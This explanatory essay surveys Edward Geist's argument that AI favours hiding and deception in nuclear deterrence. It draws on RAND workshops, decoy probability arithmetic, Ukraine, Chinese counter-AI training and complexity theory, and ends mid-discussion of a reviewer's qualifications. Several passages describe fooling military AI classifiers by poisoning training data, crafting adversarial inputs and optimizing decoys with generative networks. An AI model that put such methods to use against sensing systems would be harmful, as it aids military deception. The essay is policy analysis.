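# Edward Geist's argument that AI will make deception central to nuclear deterrence

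## The belief since the 1990s that sensors and computers would expose nuclear forces

Edward Geist is a policy researcher at the RAND Corporation, an American research organization that does much of its work for the US military. Geist argues that artificial intelligence (AI) will not let nuclear-armed states find and destroy one another's hidden weapons, because the same technology also helps the side that hides and deceives. Geist concludes that deception will become central to nuclear deterrence, and makes this argument most fully in the 2023 book *Deterrence under Uncertainty*. In *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a review of the book, Lin (2025) says its core claim is that more sensor data will not make well-hidden forces vulnerable. RAND's *Edward Geist* page lists earlier work on the Fukushima reactor accident and Russian military strategy, and several reports since 2024 on the limits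 of AI.

Geist disputes the belief, which took hold in American military circles in the 1990s, that enough sensors and computing power will lift the fog of war. The fog of war is a commander's uncertainty about where forces are, what they can do and what the enemy intends. If the belief is correct, nuclear forces that survive by hiding will soon be unable to hide.

### Second-strike forces and strategic stability

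Under nuclear deterrence, a state refrains from attacking because it expects retaliation. The threat of retaliation is credible only if some of the defender's weapons would survive an attack and still reach their targets. These weapons make up a second-strike force. They guard against a disarming strike, a first strike meant to destroy a state's nuclear forces before it can use them.

In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, Lieber and Press (2017) name three ways a state can protect its weapons from attack. It can harden them in reinforced silos, conceal them by moving and hiding them, or build a force so large and varied that some of it is bound to survive. Hardening has lost much of its value. Lieber and Press estimate that a single warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance by 2017. Arsenals have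 also shrunk since the Cold War, which leaves less redundancy. States therefore rely more on concealment than they once did.

*The Standstill Conundrum* (Gottemoeller, 2021) explains that the United States, Britain and France rely on missile submarines in the deep ocean. Russia and China, which are land powers, have built submarines too, but they put most of their second-strike effort into mobile missiles, which keep moving and can hide in terrain such as the Russian taiga. Submarines and mobile launchers are both fairly easy to destroy once found, so their protection depends almost entirely on the enemy not knowing where they are.

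*The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (Bracken, 2020) stresses a further weakness of mobile launchers. They are easy targets when bunched together at their bases, so they have to disperse to be safe. But a mass dispersal, which no country has ever carried out in full, would produce radio traffic, convoys, road closures and many phone pictures, and it might frighten the enemy into attacking first.

Governments may have to launch missiles in known silos before incoming warheads land, so they keep these missiles on high alert. A government with a secure second-strike force, such as submarines at sea, can wait through a false alarm, or even a real attack, before deciding whether to launch. Strategists therefore connect second-strike forces with strategic stability, a condition in which no nuclear-armed rival has a rational reason to strike first or escalate to nuclear use.

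*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) divides strategic stability by time scale. First-strike stability holds when no state can launch a surprise attack without seriously fearing a devastating reply. Crisis stability means preventing or managing escalation in confrontations like those over Berlin and Cuba in the early 1960s. Arms race stability holds when neither side has an exploitable military advantage. These aims conflict, since a promise of huge, automatic retaliation is a good way to deter a surprise attack but very dangerous during a crisis.

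### Why a disarming strike has to be almost perfect

A disarming strike can destroy most of the enemy's weapons and still fail, because the remainder can destroy cities. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker faces 20 mobile launchers and has a 90 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 20 is about 12 percent (0.9^20), and on average two survive. If the attacker's chance against each launcher rises to 99 percent, the chance of complete success rises to about 82 percent. To be 95 percent sure of destroying them all, the attacker needs about a 99.7 percent chance against each launcher.

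That probability is the product of several others. An attacker who locates 95 percent of launchers and destroys 95 percent of those located has a probability of about 0.9 of destroying any given launcher. Extra warheads improve only the second step, destroying a launcher that has been located. Two independent shots, each with a 90 percent chance of destroying a target at a known position, have a 99 percent chance together, but a second warhead doesn't help if both are aimed at the wrong place.

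The assumption of independence matters because correlated errors make complete success more likely but failure much worse. Twenty launchers might all escape because one kind of decoy causes errors in the software that interprets every sensor. Suppose the attacker's system works well nine times in ten, destroying each launcher with probability 0.99, but one time in ten it fails across the whole scene and the probability falls to 0.09. Each launcher still faces a 0.9 chance of destruction overall, and the average number of survivors is still two. Yet the chance of destroying all 20 is now about 74 percent, compared with 12 percent if the errors were independent, and there is a one-in-ten chance that about 18 launchers survive. An attacker with no way of telling beforehand which case applied would be risking its country's survival.

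Movement makes the attack even harder, because a launcher can drive off during the missile's flight even if the attacker knew exactly where it was at launch. Geist and Lohn report a RAND model in which covering a single launcher takes three 475-kiloton warheads, or five of 100 kilotons, delivered by submarine-launched missiles with a flight time of ten minutes. One or two cruise missiles fired from close by could be enough. But the attacker would first have to move forces close to the launchers, the opportunity to strike would last only minutes, and the defender would probably notice the buildup and panic. Missile defenses would help the attacker somewhat, since an attacker who can shoot down a few missiles can tolerate a few surviving launchers.

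### Forecasts of a transparent battlefield

American planners were trying to use computers to target mobile missile launchers before the Cold War ended. Geist and Lohn describe the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment, a research project of the late 1980s. Its designers wanted expert systems, an older kind of AI built on explicit rules, to turn reconnaissance data into plans for attacking Soviet mobile missiles with B-2 bombers.

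The broader optimism dates from 1991, when an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait with remarkably few losses. Lin writes that many military decision-makers concluded from the war that a revolution in battlefield awareness was close. The coalition also had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles, as Lieber and Press point out, but this warning got less attention.

In October 1996, General Ronald Fogleman, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, made the most quoted forecast. He predicted that within the first quarter of the 21st century, the military would be able to locate, follow and aim weapons at "anything that moves on the surface of the Earth." According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000), Air Force leaders thought they could already do this in any one area where they concentrated their sensors, but that doing it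 everywhere would take at least another decade. General Michael Ryan, by then the chief of staff, expected algorithms to merge satellite photographs, intercepted signals, drone video and radar images until targets stood out by themselves. Combining reports from many sensors into one estimate of which targets exist and where they are is usually called information fusion.

The magazine's article also contains some evidence against this belief. During the 1999 air war over Kosovo, the Air Force sometimes needed as little as 12 minutes to redirect a spy plane and pass target data to an attacking aircraft. Yet experts had to visit the sites in person to count the Serb vehicles and guns that NATO had destroyed and check which wrecks were decoys. Ryan, too, doubted that commanders would ever have perfect information and wanted them to be skeptical of their data.

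Admiral William Owens, a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, went further in *Lifting the Fog of War* (2001), written with Ed Offley. He predicted that American commanders would see "everything of military significance" in the combat area (quoted in Lin's review). Geist replies that computers cannot be counted on to lift the fog of war, and he bases this on theoretical limits of computing.

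Other writers applied the idea to nuclear forces. Lieber and Press argued in 2017 that better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, together with faster processing, were making these forces harder to hide than ever before. But they wrote that finding mobile forces "remains a major challenge," and they expected the most powerful countries to keep survivable arsenals while weaker ones struggled to do so. They added that submarines have never been inherently safe, noting that in parts of the Cold War the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on deployment.

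Bracken emphasized the use of AI to combine sources that are weak alone into a usable picture. These might include a satellite photograph that may be hours old by the time anyone reads it, a spy's snapshot with GPS coordinates, or a hacked phone carried by a soldier on the missile crew. According to Lin's review, Geist says Bracken thinks an age of "splendid situational awareness" has arrived. That overstates Bracken's position, since he expressly declined to claim that any single technology could find the missiles. He described the rivalry as a contest between an organization built to hunt and one built to hide.

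Commercial satellites already pass over the same spot several times a day and can image through darkness and cloud, and AI can sort the results. Gottemoeller therefore expected in 2021 that Russian and Chinese mobile missiles would lose their concealment in the foreseeable future, and that all the major nuclear powers would lose the security of their second-strike forces in 20 or 25 years, by the early to mid-2040s. Gottemoeller was more tentative about submarines, having long doubted that anyone could make the seas transparent, but reopened the question because of progress in quantum sensing, which promises far more sensitive detectors. James Johnson, also writing in 2021 and also quoted by Lin, held that AI could make the hunt for mobile nuclear arsenals "faster, cheaper, and more effective than before." But a disarming strike requires near-perfect detection, and detection could improve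 greatly without coming close to that.

Fogleman's quarter century is now over. Outsiders can't easily judge how much of the forecast came true because, as Bracken notes, every country keeps its plans for hunting mobile missiles highly secret. Public assessments still treat the exposure of the major arsenals as a future possibility. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to a 2026 roundtable in the *Texas National Security Review*, suggests only that AI-enabled surveillance, together with autonomous swarms and very fast munitions, could put mobile missiles and submarines at "some additional risk." Calabria (2026), in *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit*, judges that the American arsenal is for now secure from attack and able to strike back at any adversary, though AI could change that. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap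 Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, the change comes by the mid-2030s and mainly through industry, as AI-assisted research makes weapons so cheap that the leading country can build a disarming force faster than its rivals can build countermeasures.

These are strategic judgments, and none includes an estimate of how often a searcher could locate a given launcher on a given day. *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (Karadeniz, 2025), another review of the book, reports Geist's view that forces still evade detection, despite much better sensors, by exploiting mobility, ambiguity and complicated terrain. The judgments are consistent with that view, but they are weaker evidence about small arsenals. Bracken thought that Pakistan and North Korea had been slow to grasp how exposed their mobile missiles were becoming.

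### The 2018 RAND paper

Geist worked on the problem before Bracken and Gottemoeller wrote about it. His 2018 paper with Andrew Lohn grew out of three workshops that RAND held in May and June 2017 on how AI might affect nuclear security by 2040. Sixteen people, many of them RAND researchers, met in Santa Monica and worked through invented crises, including one in which Pakistan uses tactical nuclear weapons to make an invading Indian force withdraw. The 19 people who met in San Francisco included prominent AI researchers and weapons experts from the national laboratories. The last group, 15 people in Arlington, Virginia, included officials from the Army, the Defense Department and the State Department, and considered how to address the problems raised at the first two workshops.

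This method collected informed opinion from a rather small sample. Geist and Lohn warned that the AI engineers who took part were probably more interested in safety than most of their profession.

The paper sets aside the possibilities that AI stalls, because little would change, and that superintelligence arrives, because nuclear strategy would then be a minor detail. For the case in which AI becomes very capable but still makes mistakes, Geist and Lohn sorted the experts into camps. "Complacents" thought the data were too poor, and telling real launchers from decoys too hard, even for advanced AI. "Alarmists" thought AI would upset the nuclear balance, and could do so even if it didn't work, because a state that believes its launchers are exposed may build more weapons or strike first. "Subversionists" focused on how an adversary could trick the AI.

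Geist and Lohn came close to the Alarmists' point about perception when they discussed mobile launchers. They wrote that AI might be destabilizing because it works just well enough to add to uncertainty. They thought Russia had returned to large silo-based missiles, which it might have to launch while under attack, partly in response to fears of this kind.

The paper discusses deception at some length. In San Francisco, one group, mostly nuclear-security experts, concluded that AI could track and target a rival's retaliatory forces. Another group disagreed. Its members included a leading expert on generative adversarial networks, a technique in which one neural network learns to make fakes realistic enough to fool another. They argued that most machine learning is inherently open to manipulation, so states could use such methods to stop an adversary from tracking their launchers.

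Geist and Lohn described several ways a hider could defeat a finder's AI system. The hider can hack the system or corrupt its training data. Corrupting the data does not require a break-in, because a state can behave in peacetime in ways that set a false precedent. The hider can also manipulate the inputs to a trained system. Researchers had already made changes to images that people could not see but that led a classifier to put them in whatever category the attackers chose. In a nuclear setting, the equivalent might be to move forces in a particular pattern. Such attacks can work without any access to the trained system, so guarding it closely is not enough to prevent them.

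Geist and Lohn saw that deceiving AI could either strengthen or weaken stability. A state confident that it can fool a system searching for its second-strike force may trust that force again, which restores stability. But a state may be tempted to strike first if it is confident that it can fool its rival's early-warning AI. The officials in Arlington suggested attacking the sensors and communications that feed the algorithm instead of the algorithm itself. They reached no consensus on generative adversarial techniques, and the paper suggests this may be because most of them did not know the technical details.

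In 2018, one camp already believed that a hider could turn machine learning against a finder, mostly by fooling particular algorithms. Fog-of-war machines, Geist's later term for automated systems that plan deception, take this idea much further. Overall, though, the workshop participants leaned the other way and agreed that AI had significant potential to undermine nuclear deterrence by 2040.

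## From 2019: How AI could help the side that hides

A year after the paper with Lohn, Geist and Blumenthal (2019) made a broader claim in *Military Deception*: AI may help the side hiding its forces (the hider) as much as, and perhaps more than, the side looking for them (the finder). Geist and Marjory Blumenthal, another RAND researcher, wrote the essay for the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which had asked for ideas on how AI would change war.

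### From improvised tricks to optimized deception

Sun Tzu put deception at the center of all warfare, while Clausewitz thought it a last resort for commanders with no better options. In theory a deceiver has a large advantage, because they know the truth and know that the enemy is looking for signs of it. Geist and Blumenthal therefore asked why deception doesn't already dominate war.

Their main answer is that people have always planned deception haphazardly. British deception planners in the Second World War worked like "college students perpetrating a hoax," in a phrase the essay quotes, and still persuaded the Germans to expect the invasion of France at Pas-de-Calais instead of Normandy. Commanders also hesitate to divert troops and equipment from the fighting for a ruse whose benefits they can't estimate, and which is worse than useless if the enemy sees through it.

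Geist and Blumenthal thought AI could change this because researchers had built systems that optimize deception. Their main example was the generative adversarial network, in which two neural networks train each other. The generator turns random numbers into an image. The discriminator receives a mixture of real images and the generator's fakes, and estimates the probability that each is real. After each round, the training program adjusts the discriminator to make fewer mistakes, and adjusts the generator so that it causes more of them.

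If half the images are real, the best possible discriminator gives an image x a probability of being real of p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_fake(x)), where p_real(x) and p_fake(x) measure how common images like x are among the real images and among the fakes. Once the generator produces every kind of image as often as it occurs in reality, this probability is one half for every image, and the discriminator can do no better than guess at random.

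The same method could produce false sensor signatures, the patterns by which sensors recognize an object, such as its radar reflection, heat or radio traffic. A generator trained on recordings of a real missile launcher could learn what a convincing fake requires. The state would still have to reproduce that pattern physically, with decoys and transmitters, and Geist and Blumenthal describe no test in which anyone did so. Image generation has largely switched to other techniques since 2019, but their argument depends only on a computer being able to improve a fake by repeatedly testing it against a detector.

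The hider has better data for this work than the finder. It can measure its own launchers as often as it likes and build a detailed model of them, while the finder has to train its algorithms on whatever it can collect from a distance, some of it false. Lin adds that a state can test countermeasures in its own simulated attacks, whereas the attacker has to plan without knowing which ones it will face. Lin also cites two earlier examples of countermeasures. When missile defenses threatened ballistic missiles, states added multiple warheads and devices to help the missiles get through. When radar exposed bombers, air forces flew lower, jammed the radar and released chaff, a cloud of material that reflects radar waves.

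Software that detects fakes may not help the finder much. It works by finding small statistical differences between real and fake examples, so its developers need examples they know are real. The hider can keep these scarce, and Geist and Blumenthal suggest that the hider could also add the telltale flaws of a fake to its genuine radio traffic.

But the hider has incomplete knowledge too. It knows its launchers well but has to guess how the enemy's sensors and software work. A decoy that fools the hider's own detector may fail against one that measures something else. In a Coda Story article, Geist describes how others could take AI researchers' techniques and "invert them to optimize deception." AI can also expose manipulation by comparing different sets of data, according to the same article.

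### False certainty and ambiguity

A deceiver can try to make the enemy believe something false or leave the enemy unable to decide what to believe. Ryan and Singer (2025), in *The Future of Deception in War*, call these M-type and A-type deception, following Donald Daniel and Katherine Herbig. M-type deception reduces ambiguity by making the wrong answer look attractive, as the Allies did with Pas-de-Calais. An article in War on the Rocks illustrates A-type deception, which increases ambiguity, with Operation Bodyguard, the wider Allied plan to keep Hitler guessing whether the invasion would come in France, Norway or the Balkans.

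Military planners have traditionally preferred to deceive an enemy by making him more certain of a particular falsehood. A 1981 CIA research project, which Ryan and Singer summarize, advised doing this wherever possible. US doctrine requires a deception plan to produce a specific enemy decision, because changing what the enemy believes is of no use on its own.

Hiding nuclear forces is an unusual case because the hider wants the enemy to do nothing. Ambiguity is enough for that, since a leader who can't tell which of many objects are launchers has no sound basis for a disarming strike. False certainty could even be dangerous, because an enemy who wrongly believes it has found every launcher may attack.

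Geist and Blumenthal illustrate ambiguity with a picture that spread online in 2019. The picture, made by a generative adversarial network, looks at first like an ordinary indoor scene, but no one can name any object in it. They asked whether a military could create the same effect across a whole region with decoys, false radio traffic and careful arrangements of real equipment. Expensive sensors would then collect plenty of data that neither software nor human analysts could interpret.

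### Fog-of-war machines and "Anti-WOPR"

The 2019 essay mentions fog-of-war machines only briefly, but Geist made them the subject of the fifth chapter of *Deterrence under Uncertainty*. According to Karadeniz, a fog-of-war machine in the book is a system of deception that combines techniques such as faked images and intercepted signals, objects designed to mislead AI classifiers, and false information fed to the enemy in real time. The system can also give the enemy more information than it can interpret.

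The term "Anti-WOPR" comes from the 1983 film *WarGames*. WOPR, short for War Operation Plan Response, is a military computer that shows American officers a simulated Soviet missile attack, which they mistake for a real one. The chapter before the one on fog-of-war machines is titled "Recipe for a WOPR." According to Karadeniz, Geist advises states to worry less about building an all-knowing war computer and more about defeating a rival's. An Anti-WOPR succeeds if the enemy never gets a reliable view of the battlefield, even if its owner doesn't have one either.

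Geist expects states to "seek security by impairing their adversaries' situational awareness" (quoted by Karadeniz). The book also describes "engineered multistability," a deliberate form of ambiguity. People can see a multistable picture in more than one way, like a line drawing of a cube that seems to face first up and then down. A state would arrange its forces so that each sensor reading supports several reasonable interpretations and the enemy can't quickly confirm or rule out any of them.

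### An illustration: one launcher among nine decoys

The book's table of contents lists an appendix called "A Bayesian Perspective on Camouflage, Concealment, and Deception." Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. An example with invented numbers shows why decoys matter so much.

Suppose that one launcher stands among nine decoys. A sensor flags the launcher as real 90 percent of the time and flags each decoy 9 percent of the time. Before the sensor looks, any given object has a 10 percent chance of being the launcher. If the sensor flags it, the probability becomes

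(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.09) = 0.09 / 0.171 ≈ 53 percent.

Suppose the hider improves the decoys until the sensor flags them 90 percent of the time as well. The probability that a flagged object is the launcher falls to 0.09 / 0.9, or 10 percent, the same as before the finder looked. The sensor still detects the launcher just as often, but its reports no longer help the finder distinguish the launcher from the decoys.

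| Situation | Launcher flagged | Each decoy flagged | Chance that a flagged object is the launcher | Average number of flagged objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 crude decoys | 90% | 9% | 53% | 1.7 |
| 9 good decoys | 90% | 90% | 10% | 9.0 |
| 90 crude decoys | 90% | 9% | 10% | 9.0 |
| 9 crude decoys, launcher made to look like one | 9% | 9% | 10% | 0.9 |
| 9 crude decoys, two independent sensors must agree | 81% | 0.8% | 92% | 0.9 |

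Nine good decoys protect the launcher as well as 90 crude ones, so the hider can build better decoys instead of more of them. The hider can also keep the decoys as they are and make the real launcher look like one, much as Geist and Blumenthal proposed for radio traffic.

A second sensor helps the finder a great deal if the decoys fool it no more often than the first and the two err independently, but it adds nothing if the decoys fool it every time they fool the first. Even with two good sensors, a finder that waits for both to detect the launcher misses it 19 percent of the time, which is far too often for a disarming strike.

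Decoys do not make a launcher invulnerable, however, because an attacker who knows where the launcher and its nine decoys are can try to destroy all ten. At three large warheads per launcher, the figure in the RAND model that Geist and Lohn reported, an attacker would need 60 warheads for 20 launchers, or 600 if each launcher had nine convincing decoys. Geist and Blumenthal accepted this limit, noting that deception can misdirect an attack but does not protect against strikes that hit.

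Misdirected weapons can also kill civilians. In *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War* (July 2026), Corn asked who would be responsible if a fog-of-war machine caused such deaths. Corn thinks it would be hard to hold the deceiver responsible under the law of armed conflict unless the deceiver took control of the weapon itself, though foreseeable harm could still matter.

### Deception in Ukraine

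The war in Ukraine has tested deception against drones, commercial satellites and intercepted communications. Mick Ryan, a retired general, and Peter Warren Singer, a strategist at the think tank New America, studied the war on several visits and interviewed political and military leaders. They conclude that "battlefield transparency" is probably an overstatement, because both sides have achieved surprise, which would be impossible on a truly transparent battlefield.

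The closest case to nuclear missile launchers is that of HIMARS, the truck-mounted rocket launchers that the United States supplied to Ukraine in 2022. Ukraine deployed decoys alongside them to draw Russian strikes away from the real ones. In 2024 Ukraine concealed its plan to attack the Russian region of Kursk without hiding the troops. It assembled them in the neighboring Sumy region, supposedly to defend against a Russian incursion, and encouraged the existing Russian belief that Ukraine was too weak for a large offensive. The deception could have worked even if Russian sensors had recorded every vehicle correctly, because it concerned the troops' purpose.

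In Ukraine's failed counteroffensive of 2023, by contrast, Russia knew well in advance where the main attack would fall. Leaked secret documents from Ukraine's partners had revealed the assault force's structure and possible routes, public statements had given away the likely timing, and Russia had penetrated Ukrainian communications. Some Russian commanders understood the plan better than the Ukrainian units carrying it out. Ryan and Singer add that large concentrations of forces are now "almost assured of detection," even where defenses can protect them.

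Decoys have also become harder to use. Both armies have learned that a dummy in a field is no longer believable without heat, occasional radio transmissions and vehicle tracks. A Ukrainian officer who had commanded a tank brigade told Ryan and Singer that deception methods from a year earlier no longer worked. This fits the decoy calculation, in which a fake's value depends on how closely it resembles the real thing on every sensor the enemy uses.

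Ryan and Singer provide good evidence that deception can survive modern surveillance, but much weaker evidence that AI favors the hider. People planned the ruses they describe, and most of the military AI they found in Ukraine helped analyze data, guide drones or find targets. When they suggest that AI may favor the hider, they cite Geist and Blumenthal's essay, so that passage isn't independent support for the essay's argument. They also don't count how often decoys drew fire compared with real launchers, which would be the most useful figure for testing the argument.

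Deception has also helped attackers. *Wars of Deception are Becoming the Norm. America Isn't Ready* (Singer, 2025) describes how Ukraine hid small drones in tractor-trailers and used them to blow up a dozen of Russia's most valuable aircraft at distant bases. Some were long-range bombers that belong to Russia's nuclear forces. Singer also cites the surprise Israeli and American attacks on Iran in 2025. Geist and Blumenthal had expected better deception to sometimes benefit the attacker, but these cases make it hard to treat deception simply as a way to protect second-strike forces.

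### Chinese training against military AI

China's armed forces have begun to train for what they call "counter-AI warfare." According to *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025), troops learn to change how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors, put false data into an opponent's systems and overload its computers with noise. They also practice noticing when their own AI is wrong. The full article in Defense One (2025) adds that Chinese companies now sell counter-AI products for physical deception and electronic warfare, as well as software.

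Defcros News' *China's War Planners View AI as a New Tool for Deception* describes an exercise at the Zhurihe training base in which the attackers seemed to have destroyed the defenders' artillery. The controllers then revealed that decoy guns had misdirected the attackers, who had lost more than half their units. This is independent evidence that a major nuclear power takes the idea of using AI for deception seriously enough to spend money and training time on it. But because the Chinese army designed and judged the exercise itself, the result is not evidence that the methods work against a capable opponent.

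### RAND's 2026 analysis

The most developed version of the argument since the book is in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, which RAND published in January 2026. Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) compare hiding with finding as one of the four competitions. Geist is one of the seven authors, so their support for fog-of-war machines isn't independent of Geist's earlier work, but six other analysts also signed the report.

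ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* explains how Geist and Blumenthal imagine such a machine. It would be planning software that coordinates swarms of physical and electronic decoys, generates false radio traffic and moves real forces when satellites are not overhead. It might even reveal some real forces on purpose if that added to the confusion. The software would treat creating confusion as an optimization problem and keep solving it as conditions changed, so deception would no longer depend on talented amateurs, as Geist and Blumenthal thought it had in the past. Their argument also relies on information fusion remaining difficult, even for a very capable AI.

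Their work is a conceptual analysis of how the competition might develop, which they describe as a preliminary assessment. They also expect AI to make large numbers of cheap, accurate drones more valuable than a few expensive aircraft, which may even help the finder. Cheap drones can serve as decoys, but they can also search more ground and make it affordable to attack every suspicious object, including the fakes.

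### What carries over to nuclear forces

In conventional war, an army that finds half of the enemy's artillery has gained a great deal. But a disarming strike has to destroy almost all of the enemy's nuclear weapons, so deception that works only some of the time can be enough for the side hiding them.

Mobile missiles have other advantages over the forces in Ukraine. Once they have left their bases, they don't need to gather in one place to be useful, so the near-certain detection of massed troops is less of a problem for them. Launchers deep inside Russia or China are also far from the Ukrainian front, where drones watch almost all movement for many kilometers. But a small country such as North Korea has much less room, and the attack on the Russian bomber bases showed that distance doesn't always protect a target.

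A second-strike force has to stay hidden for decades, which gives the enemy time to study the same launchers and decoys again and again. Ukraine only had to mislead Russia about Kursk until the attack began, and it quickly found out whether the ruse had worked. Accurate feedback is important, according to the CIA's deception maxims, but a state at peace may never learn whether its rival believes the decoys. The rival could also learn which objects are real from a well-placed spy or a breached network, much as leaks and intercepted communications exposed the Ukrainian plan in 2023.

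The evidence is weakest for submarines. None of the Ukrainian or Chinese cases involves hiding a missile submarine, and a dummy rocket launcher in a field is poor evidence for how well a decoy would work if it had to move and sound like a submarine in the open ocean. Karadeniz reports that Geist considers the techniques that might reveal submarines to be also the most powerful tools for defeating such a search. Lin likewise expects navies to respond to better detection with decoys and measures against sensors. Both expectations are reasonable given how militaries have responded to new sensors in the past, but there is much less direct evidence for them than for the claim that decoys can protect launchers on land.

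## 2023: Why more data and computing power would not remove uncertainty

In *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, Geist also argues that more data and computing power won't let the finder overcome the uncertainty that fog-of-war machines create. New computers and networks have repeatedly disappointed the militaries that bought them, and in a passage quoted by Lin, Geist calls this pattern "a straightforward implication of theoretical computer science." According to Karadeniz's review in Insight Turkey, Geist traces the pattern back to the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, an American air-defense computer network of the 1950s.

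Geist gives two independent reasons why uncertainty would remain. Battlefield data may be false or incomplete, and collecting more may not show which parts to trust. Even if every report is true, working out what the data imply may take far too long.

### Unreliable data

Lin quotes Geist's examples of bad data, which include faulty sensors, drunk meteorologists and disinformation planted by enemy agents. To use such reports, an analyst needs a theory of which ones to ignore and how much weight to give the rest. The analyst can't get that theory from the reports, because any report about the reliability of the others may be unreliable too. Lin adds that the analyst's conclusions get worse if the theory is wrong.

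Collecting more data doesn't correct an error that the hider has added to every reading. Suppose a sensor locates a launcher with a typical random error of 100 meters. Averaging 100 independent readings cuts the error to about 10 meters. But if the hider uses a false transmitter to shift every reading by two kilometers, the average is still about two kilometers off, and the finder is much more confident in it.

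Repeated readings also don't help against a decoy that produces every possible reading as often as a real launcher does. Even a million readings would not change the odds that the object is a launcher.

A finder can sometimes estimate reliability from how often its sources agree. Suppose two sensors sort objects into launchers and decoys. Each is right with the same probability p, whatever the object, and they err independently. They then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². If they agree 82 percent of the time, p is 90 percent, and the finder has learned this without inspecting a single object. (The equation also allows 10 percent, so the finder has to assume that its sensors do better than chance.)

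This method assumes that the two sensors' errors are independent. That assumption does not come from the data, and a hider can undermine it with decoys that fool both sensors at once. The sensors will then agree more often, so the finder will overrate their accuracy. A spy, a captured decoy or a close look at a wreck could correct the mistake, so Geist's argument is strongest against a finder that has only remote sensors.

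### Tracking and the number of possibilities

Intractability is a separate problem. As Lin explains it, many different situations on the battlefield could have produced the same sensor data. More data rule some of them out, but the computer has to reconcile each new report with all the others. Geist compares this to a bureaucracy in which a clerk can't sign one form until the applicant has filled in another, so approval may be possible in principle but still take centuries.

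Tracking mobile launchers is a good example. Suppose a satellite detects 10 vehicles on one pass and 10 on the next. To follow them, the finder has to decide which later detection belongs to which earlier one. There are 10 choices for the first vehicle, nine for the second and so on, which makes 3,628,800 possible pairings. With 20 vehicles there are about 2.4 × 10^18. A computer checking a billion pairings a second would take about 77 years to check them all. In the same time, a computer a thousand times faster could check all the pairings for at most 22 vehicles.

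But a problem with a huge number of possibilities can still be easy to solve. In 1955 the mathematician Harold Kuhn published the Hungarian method, which finds the best pairing without listing them all. The finder gives each possible pair a penalty, with higher penalties for less plausible movements between the two positions. Subtracting the same amount from every penalty in one row or column of the table lowers the total for every complete pairing equally, so the pairing with the lowest total stays the same. The algorithm adjusts the table in this way until it can build a complete pairing out of zeros. Later versions need a number of steps roughly proportional to n³ for n vehicles, so 20 vehicles take a fraction of a second.

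| Vehicles | Pairings across two passes | n³ | Groupings across three passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6 million | 1,000 | 1.3 × 10^13 |
| 20 | 2.4 × 10^18 | 8,000 | 5.9 × 10^36 |
| 30 | 2.7 × 10^32 | 27,000 | 7.0 × 10^64 |

The difficulty starts with a third pass. If the finder can judge each step of a track separately, it can solve the problem two passes at a time. But often it must consider three positions together to tell whether they form a smooth path or an implausible zigzag. No one has a method like Kuhn's for choosing the best set of triples, and there is a theoretical reason to think that none exists.

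### What NP-hard means

In complexity theory, an algorithm counts as fast if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n³. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a fast algorithm can solve. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a fast algorithm can check a proposed solution, whether or not any fast algorithm can find one. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would provide a fast algorithm for every problem in NP.

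In *Reducibility Among Combinatorial Problems* (1972), the computer scientist Richard Karp proved that three-way matching is NP-hard. In Karp's version, the task is to decide whether some triples from a permitted list cover every item in three sets exactly once. Finding the most plausible set of triples, as a tracker must, is at least as hard.

The practical meaning of this theorem depends on whether P and NP are different. If they are, as most computer scientists have long expected, no algorithm is both fast and correct on every three-way matching problem. If they are the same, an algorithm exists that is fast in the theoretical sense but could still be too slow to use. In either case, the theorem does not give the time needed for 20 particular launchers on a particular road network, because it describes how the time grows as the problem gets larger without limit.

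### Exact and approximate inference

Tracking is one example of reasoning under uncertainty, and the general problem is hard too. A Bayesian network, a standard way to represent such problems, links uncertain facts, such as whether a launcher is at a site, whether the crew has put out a decoy and whether a radar shows an echo. It gives the probability of each fact for every combination of its direct causes. In a network of 100 yes-or-no facts, there are about 10^30 possible combinations of answers.

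Gregory Cooper, a researcher in medical computing, proved in 1990 that finding exact probabilities in these networks is NP-hard. His proof starts with a known NP-hard puzzle, which asks whether any assignment of true and false to a set of variables can satisfy a list of conditions. He turns the puzzle into a network in which each variable is a coin flip and a final node is true only if the flips satisfy every condition. The final node has a probability above zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a method that always computed that probability quickly would also solve the puzzle quickly.

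Estimating the probabilities can also be intractable. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that once the network includes observed evidence, it is NP-hard to guarantee an estimate within any fixed error below one half. This is a very weak guarantee, since a program that always output "50 percent" would never be off by more than one half.

With one simple method of estimation, extra data can increase the computation needed. The computer simulates random battlefields, discards those that don't match the sensor reports, and counts how many of the rest have the launcher at a given site. If each report eliminates half of the battlefields that matched all the earlier ones, only about one in a million remains after 20 reports, and each further report doubles the number of simulations needed. Better algorithms avoid this waste in many networks, but Dagum and Luby's result implies that no algorithm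 avoids it in all of them, assuming that P and NP differ (or a slightly stronger condition, for methods that use random numbers).

But Lin goes too far in writing that even small amounts of extra data increase the need for computing faster than anyone can supply it, because extra data can also make the work easier. A launcher driving at 40 kilometers an hour covers 120 kilometers between satellite passes three hours apart, so many pairings are plausible. If a drone observes the area every minute, the launcher moves less than 700 meters between observations, and with launchers five kilometers apart, only one pairing makes sense.

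### Lin's two qualifications

Lin, who otherwise admires the book, points out that these results concern the worst case. On most battlefields a system might perform acceptably, and its designers may know enough about the problem to show that the worst case won't arise. For example, heavy launchers need strong bridges and wide roads, which rules out many possibilities before the computer begins.

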